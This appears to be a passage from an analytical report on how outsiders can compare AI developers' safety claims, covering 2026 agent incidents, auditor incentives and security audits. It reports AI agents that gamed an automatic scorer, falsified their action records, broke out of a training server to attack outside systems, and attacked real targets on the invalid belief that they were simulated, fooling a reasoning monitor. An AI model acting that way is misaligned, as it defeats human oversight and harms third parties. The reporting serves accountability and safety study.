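### Speed and candour

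A developer's response to an incident can be more informative than its count, because an outsider can judge the response from a single case.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to link the attack to its own agents, and then told the public within a day. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and about seven months to find the fourth. OpenAI was much faster by these figures, but it had an advantage because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and said so. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

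OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. By May 26, agents in training were leaving each other messages on an internal server meant only to supply them with software, and had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this at about that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. They closed the routes they knew about, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

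The fault recurred within a day of the restart, which is stronger evidence against OpenAI's handling of the problem than the count of one incident. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

By contrast, UK AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. But the agents had been misbehaving for up to three days by then. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute admits it had no system for watching the test as it ran.

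Candour is harder to judge. Most of what the companies published seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off how powerful the models were, though Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected it was. OpenAI had little to gain from revealing that its staff had let the June test continue, and California has since sued the company over the attack.

How much outsiders can infer about a developer from a disclosure depends on the circumstances. OpenAI's first announcement is weak evidence of candour because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. A secretive company might have come forward then too. Anthropic's victims didn't know they had been attacked, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But it published nine days after its main rival had admitted something worse, which made its own admission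 less embarrassing.

Both companies' first accounts were also too favorable to them. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the earlier warnings, perhaps because its leaders had not yet heard about them. The warnings appeared in the technical report five weeks later.

Anthropic's first account, in July, included a comparative safety claim based on four differences from OpenAI's case. Anthropic said that it had found the incidents through its own review, its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, the test's set-up was more at fault than the models, and its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. By September, Anthropic had retreated from the last two points. It now thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. When it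 re-ran the newest model from points in the original record, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Within six weeks, Anthropic's own experiments had undermined half of the July comparison. Anthropic published the results and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs. When comparing developers, outsiders should give little weight to a developer's first account and more weight to whether the developer later corrects it against its own interest.

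### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate within weeks of the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at its offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

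The inquiry changed the public account of why the agents broke in. OpenAI said in July that its models were after the test's solutions. METR found that many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by permitted means. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. At least 96 of the records contained small trials in which an agent had falsified what the record showed it doing. So the models were prepared to deceive the system that graded them, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on such records to judge a model's safety.

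METR described the inquiry's limits at length:

- OpenAI set the period under review, which left out the training incidents in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
- METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
- METR could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.
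- The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out.
- OpenAI had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also disclosed that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing. It stands by its findings, but an investigator that needs an invitation to its next inquiry has a reason to soften its criticism in this one. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need an invitation, and airlines can't edit its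 reports.

METR's inquiry left out the questions most useful for comparing developers. It did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. According to The Decoder, METR says that a thorough investigation needs complete records, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models involved. At OpenAI, it got most of the records and the interviews.

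Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. These better terms count in Anthropic's favour, but OpenAI gave METR access during an emergency, while Anthropic had more time to negotiate. Outsiders can compare the inquiries properly only if METR asks both companies the same questions.

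### Replaying an incident

An investigator can make up for the small number of incidents by recreating one and running it many times with different models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the institute did this with its own case. It had already dealt with security and wanted to know how the model's own failings had contributed.

In the simulated reruns, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that these problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but also reports similar results in models from other developers.

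This is more useful for comparison than the original 10 runs because the researchers could give every model the same situation. It is evidence against any claim that Anthropic's models were free of a fault found in its rivals' models, and equally against any rival's view that the July case is Anthropic's problem alone.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, the same day as the institute's analysis, so two organisations with different interests had studied the same behaviour. OpenAI and Hugging Face also had separate records of the July attack, and they established the connection by comparing stolen credentials.

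Replays can also show whether a fault persists in newer models. In a simulation Anthropic based on its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. That is a large improvement, but it does not solve the problem. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the original Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

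The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulation's results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, because Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning when its targets were real.

### What the law makes developers report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the bias from letting developers choose what to disclose. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to follow the Act.

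| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases | An annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New York State | An annual report from a new state office |
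| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No routine publication of incident reports |

The definitions exclude many incidents. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, either from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. None of the 2026 cases came close to causing such harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

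OpenAI's case might qualify for reporting under SB 53 because its agents falsified records, though the company could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that this brought nobody closer to a catastrophe. Anthropic's four cases probably would not qualify, because the company found no attempt at concealment. A complete set of SB 53 reports could therefore contain one of these five incidents or none.

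The European code is a better fit because it names serious cybersecurity breaches. Its deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that monitors its models poorly becomes aware later, or never, so it has an advantage over more careful developers even when the deadline is strict. Regulators could reduce this advantage by also requiring developers to search their records at set intervals and report how much they searched.

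None of these rules gives the public enough information to compare developers. Regulators may be able to compare them roughly using the confidential reports, but a customer can't learn from an anonymised annual total whether Anthropic or OpenAI had more incidents, or which of them discovered its own. California could name the developer involved in each incident and publish when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it, without revealing how the attack worked. Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI voluntarily published dates like these in 2026.

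## What experiments with auditors in other industries found

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of different ways to choose or pay AI auditors. The nearest study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), collected 104 audits from 25 people but did not randomly vary their incentives. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose pollution auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

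### How Gujarat's plants bought clean reports

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which had to measure pollution in three seasons of the year and report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off any firm that filed inaccurate reports.

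Auditors charged so little that many seem never to have taken the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable.

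To find out how unreliable the audits were, the economists had engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places, which they called back-checks. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

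The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just under the limit than to measure. The audits therefore hid most of the differences between plants and would have been of little use for ranking them. If AI developers' auditors behaved the same way, every developer would receive a similar, adequate-looking report, and a developer with unusually good safeguards would get no credit for them.

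### What the reform changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The economists randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
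- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year.

| Result | Old system | New system |
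|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors under the new system still reported too many plants as just below the limit. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole improvement, because the 15 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year reported compliance less often at plants that hadn't chosen them.

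About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they present evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

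Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why, since plants had little reason to care about an honest report unless the regulator was likely to act on it. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

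Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they counted the cost of pollution-control equipment but not of running it.

### Which of the four changes worked

The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new system got the whole package. There is weaker evidence about two of the changes, pay for accuracy and back-checks. Pollution readings from auditors under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, the trial's second year, just as pay for accuracy began. Nobody randomised that timing, so something else that changed for those plants then could have caused the rise. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if their work there had recently been back-checked,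 which suggests that the fear of checks had its own effect.

The changes probably depended on one another. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. A better-paid auditor whose work nobody checked could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have continued to get work even with back-checks.

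Gujarat adopted most of the package. In January 2015 its regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. India's national rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing companies with which they have ties (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). But the national rules don't address conflicts of interest that arise from how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The Gujarat trial didn't measure the effect of random assignment alone, so its 80% figure can't be applied to the national rules. Nor can it be applied to AI developers that adopt only one safeguard, such as refusing to tie an evaluator's fee to its findings.

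### Credit ratings, Enron and Boeing

Credit rating agencies offer a way to test whether it matters who pays, because some charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings the same companies received from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but not easily one that grows with the business at stake. However, the amount of business at stake wasn't assigned at random, and the study compared only two agencies.

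Griffin and Tang studied a single credit rating agency. Its internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team on the business side, and the size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had staff who could see the problem, which suggests that the bias came more from incentives than from a lack of skill.

An auditor can also depend on a client for income from other work. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk.

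Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people, is a more extreme case because the company certified much of the aircraft itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the aviation regulator's interests. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. These cases show that professional standards and a formal duty to the public are not always enough. People study them because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often such arrangements fail.

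### When companies manage the grade

Publishing a grade gives a company a reason to improve, but it can also lead the company to raise its grade without improving anything else. In 1998, Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) found that a large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that admissions fell by the same amount in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Inspection scores did rise in Los Angeles, but the fall in admissions is not sound evidence that grading made diners safer.

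New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, listing death rates for hospitals and surgeons. Providers could improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, and *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) concluded that they did. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance they led to higher spending and worse health, especially among sicker patients.

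New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill patients were, but doctors can see things about a patient that the adjustment misses. AI developers similarly know better than any rater which tests are likely to make them look bad. A developer graded on its number of incidents could improve its record by running fewer of the tests that reveal incidents, or by giving outside testers less access. Raters can reduce this problem by choosing the tests themselves and by reporting a developer's refusals alongside its results.

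### Remedies and what they cost

Companies pay for most third-party audits of their own algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (2026). Evaluators of frontier AI are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and developers' payments. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, and an industry-wide levy. They recommend none over the others because there is so little evidence, and they name the Gujarat trial as one of the few sources of it. They still wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the present arrangement became entrenched in the industry.

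Having insurers pay auditors is attractive because insurers lose money if an auditor understates a risk. But this applies only to losses they cover, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary operational risks. An insurer has much less reason to pay for a careful check on the risk of an engineered pandemic, which would cause more damage than any policy could cover. A levy or a public fund could pay for such checks, though someone would have to stop the industry or the government from influencing whoever spends the money.

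*Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditors, or a central fund should pay them. It also proposes an oversight board that could punish bad auditors, require companies to change auditors periodically and stop auditors from selling other services to their clients. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. The US body's inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for completing checklists mechanically and overlooking details. Inspection has not solved the problem, but outsiders would know less about it without the inspectors.

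Other remedies would reduce the number of people available to audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Barring all of them could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding shares directly and make everyone else disclose theirs. For the same reason, they would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit where a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive.

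A limit on income from any one client would also be hard to apply in frontier AI. Other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to stay within 15% and ten to stay within 10%, but the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. An auditor could take on clients outside frontier AI, or regulators could set a higher limit and accept more dependence.

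### How far the comparison with pollution holds

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution with standard equipment and compared it with a legal limit. A second team could repeat the measurement days later and expect a broadly similar result. Auditors can check some claims about AI safety in the same way, by measuring what share of a company's internal traffic its monitors cover, or how often a filter blocks a fixed set of requests. Back-checks would have been well suited to finding Anthropic's unfiltered exchanges with contractors. But no instrument measures whether a model would betray its developer in a situation that nobody has tested, and two honest auditors may disagree about it.

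Incentives also can't make up for skills that auditors lack. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to get the right answer but often had no incentive to do so. An AI auditor with good incentives can still miss a hidden fault or a lie from the company. Brundage and colleagues note that even financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

A back-check is less useful if both auditors make the same mistakes. This is a particular risk when auditors use AI models to read records, as METR did at OpenAI. *Who Audits Whom* warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system under audit is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose a developer's own AI monitor and an outside auditor's AI each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 5.5% of faults get past both.

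Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could disconnect their electricity after an honest report. It had disconnected about one plant in ten the year before the trial. Few AI rules set a legal limit on risk, so a critical audit often leads to no penalty. Better incentives for auditors might therefore give outsiders more accurate information about developers without making any developer safer. That information would still help outsiders test a developer's claim to be safer than its rivals.

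Random assignment would also be harder in AI because there are so few developers and evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, so a plant could hardly court every auditor it might be assigned. In AI, the handful of evaluators specialise in different dangers, so the same pairs would soon meet again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, which suits AI but gives the two sides longer to grow close. They also observe that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight.

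AI evaluators often depend on developers more for access than for money, as in METR's unpaid inquiry at OpenAI. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not change that. The law required Gujarat's plants to submit an audit, and plants in the trial had to let in the auditor assigned to them. An equivalent rule for AI would have to guarantee evaluators access as well as pay.

There are too few AI developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but a regulator could randomise claims instead of companies. Suppose nine developers each made 50 claims that an auditor could check, and the regulator told auditors which half, chosen at random, might be back-checked. A second team could later secretly check a sample from both halves, and the regulator could compare the auditors' errors. Claims from the same company wouldn't be independent, but the regulator could still learn from the 450 claims whether auditors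 of AI developers report more accurately when they know that someone may repeat their work.

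## Security audits and attempted break-ins

The AI Safety Index could not assess how well developers protect their model weights, because developers disclose so little. This part of a comparative safety claim might otherwise be easy to check, since companies in many industries already pay outsiders to audit their computer security and to try to break in.

A developer's filters and monitoring don't cover a stolen copy of its model, so security is a separate part of the claim. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a hostile state using a stolen model for its military and for surveillance. The post also considers a model copying its own weights out of the company, which a developer could miss if it watched only for human thieves.

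Security also becomes more important as filters improve. Anthropic judged in 2025 that people were more likely to get help with weapons by jailbreaking a model than by stealing one, but theft may become the easier route if jailbreaking becomes much harder. So a company with the best filters needs better security than its rivals, especially if its model is more capable.

### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates cover

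Developers that sell to businesses commonly advertise three credentials. For each, the developer pays the auditor and decides which parts of its business the audit covers.

| Credential | What the auditor checks | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether the company's security controls suit their purpose on one date (Type 1), or also worked over a period of months (Type 2) | Customers can usually read the report if they agree to keep it confidential; some companies publish a short version |
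| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for finding and managing risks to its information | A certificate with a brief statement of scope |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | A certificate with a brief statement of scope |

SOC 2 is an accountant's report, not a certificate. For ISO 27001, the company assesses its own risks, then lists which of the standard's 93 controls it applies and why it left out the others. The certifying body returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years. ISO 42001 auditors check how a company manages AI. They don't measure how dangerous a model is or try to steal it.

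Auditors also examine only samples of the records. Suppose a company gave 500 people access to a sensitive system last year and broke its own rules in ten of those cases. An auditor who checks 25 cases at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

Two developers can hold the same certificate and protect their model weights very differently. Company A's audit might cover the computers it trains models on, while Company B's covers only the service its customers use. If B also keeps copies of the weights on its research computers, the auditor never checks how well B protects those copies.

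Even when two companies' audits have the same scope, the companies may set themselves different rules. If an auditor checks that only authorised staff can access the model weights, a company that has authorised 20 people and one that has authorised 2,000 would both pass.

These audits catch basic failures, such as leaving accounts open after staff have left, so a leading developer with no such credentials would deserve suspicion. But careful and careless developers both need the credentials to win corporate customers, so holding one is almost no evidence that a developer is careful.

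### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the SL scale, instead defines each level by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
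| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

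The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and estimates which attackers could carry out each. It also recommends protections for each security level. A developer that could stop a state agency on 37 of these routes but only an amateur on the 38th would be at SL1, because a competent thief would choose the 38th.

The security level (SL) scale suits a comparative safety claim much better than ISO 27001 certificates, which don't rank the developers that hold them. A developer at SL4 should withstand attackers that would defeat one at SL2.

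The levels will need regular revision, however, because AI changes what an attacker can do with a given budget. Nevo, the report's lead author, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers who have few resources. A developer that could withstand a $10,000 attack in 2024 might not withstand one now, even with the same defences.

Two later publications extend the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. In July, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the framework to the techniques and design knowledge behind the models. It identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge and defines another five levels. A company can lock away the files that hold its weights, but a competitor might learn a valuable technique from a brief conversation or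 a glimpse of a screen. RAND calls this second framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so an assessor can use it to help grade a company, but it doesn't require the company to reach any level.

### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections come closest to SL3. The company said it designed them to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and no more than a megabyte can leave each second, copying them out would take over 11 days, which gives staff time to notice.

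Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels directly in its September 2025 framework. It recommended SL2 for models that pass its thresholds for help with weapons or hacking, and up to SL4 for models that can automate AI research. These recommendations don't show which level the company had reached.

OpenAI uses its own standards, High and Critical, which outsiders can't easily convert to RAND's scale. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* describes building security into its infrastructure and models and paying larger rewards to outsiders who report flaws. xAI said in August 2025 that it could stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models, which would be about SL3 on RAND's scale.

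No independent assessor appears to have published a grade for any of these companies. xAI made one of the clearest statements about its security, yet it had some of the lowest scores on the scorecards of published practices. If outsiders ranked developers by these statements, xAI would be level with Anthropic or slightly ahead.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Break-ins provide evidence that does not come from the developer. On October 26, 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' administration, sales, personnel and IT software. They reached salary details,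 job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems. It said the researchers saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of Washington Post reporting.

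The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how well Cathedral behaved:

- **Severity:** Cathedral's draft report describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.
- **Conduct:** Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.
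- **Detection:** Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. "Some" leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

Both companies have reasons to favour their own version. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and at least three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it. Anthropic had filed to sell shares and was fighting the Pentagon in court. One of Cathedral's founders used to be the Pentagon's chief data officer. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the draft report at the Post's invitation, had no obvious stake in the dispute. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

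The intrusion doesn't show how well Anthropic protects its weights. Cathedral says it limited what it looked at, whereas a spy could have stayed for months and used the internal messages to learn who had access to the weights and how to impersonate those people. To judge that protection, an outsider would need to know whether Cathedral tried to get from the business systems to the weights and, if it did, what stopped it.

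In April, someone had already gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor. One specialist told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing it, because the developer can still cut off the user. But together the two cases are fair evidence that Anthropic had weaker control over outside companies than over its own software.

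### Two breaches at OpenAI

With help from Claude, researchers from another security start-up, Hacktron AI, took over an OpenAI employee's account and reached the company's internal code. Hacktron says the intrusion happened on July 25, 2026 (Slashdot, *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI*, 2026) and took less than 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of hearing about them (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the code included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets".

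Both start-ups got in through software from other companies. OpenAI's discussion forum ran on a supplier's product that was still missing a fix from about a year earlier. Hacktron reached more valuable material than Cathedral, since Anthropic says nobody saw its source code. But the two start-ups had different skills, targets and stopping points, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic has better security.

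An employee allegedly carried out the second breach at OpenAI. On September 30, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that a camera OpenAI installed after the discovery recorded him checking behind the television. He pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng.

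OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That may be true, but it doesn't cover the most likely loss, which is conversations in which executives discuss research results and plans. RAND's July report explains why a few minutes of such talk could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. The device's contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), so outsiders don't know what it recorded.

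OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been in place for about two days when staff found it. Finding it that quickly counts in favour of the company's security team. But the room had no camera at first, and footage from elsewhere in the building showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. Nobody has reported a similar device at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which could mean either that nobody planted one or that nobody found it.

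### What a single break-in can show

How much outsiders should learn from a break-in depends on the attackers' skill. Suppose an expert team could break into a business system at 80% of companies with strong security and 95% of those with weak security, while an amateur could do so at 1% and 10%. The table shows how an outsider who initially sees a 50% chance that a company's security is strong should change that estimate after one attempt.

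| Attacker | Result | Probability if security is strong | Probability if security is weak | Belief that security is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | Gets in | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Expert team | Fails | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Amateur | Gets in | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Amateur | Fails | 99% | 90% | 52% |

A break-in by an amateur lowers an outsider's confidence in a developer far more than a break-in by experts, which barely changes it. This explains much of the disagreement over Cathedral. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a Trump administration official who described the intruders as "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" and worried that China could do the same. Stamos thought most companies have the same weakness. The official's description makes Anthropic look much worse, but a company with $160 million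 from investors and its own AI agents is closer to a team of experts.

Publicity also distorts the comparison, because the public usually hears about successful break-ins but not failed ones. If each team has a 5% chance of breaking into a company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% when five teams try and 64% when 20 do. A company that is famous for safety, or that pays well for reports of flaws, will probably attract more teams. OpenAI rewarded 209 reports in the first two years of its bug bounty programme, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Most of these never made the news, and nobody outside the programme knows how many attempts failed.

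Failed attempts are also weak evidence when there are only a few. If three equally skilled teams try to steal a developer's weights and all fail, outsiders can rule out only a success rate above about 63%, at 95% confidence. If one team breaks into Company A while another fails at Company B, the difference may be luck. When each attempt has a 50% chance of success, exactly one of the two will succeed half the time.

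Speed is no better as a measure. Cathedral's 12 hours and Hacktron's 72 hours don't show that OpenAI held out six times as long, because Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent days on failed attempts, and Hacktron measured the time it took to reach internal code, which Cathedral apparently never reached.

The Next Web (2026) describes a similar dispute about a test in which Mythos reportedly got into classified American systems within hours. The article concludes that the test showed how fast the model was, not that an enemy had been inside. For the same reason, outsiders shouldn't count Cathedral's intrusion as a theft.

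### Details that would also help a thief

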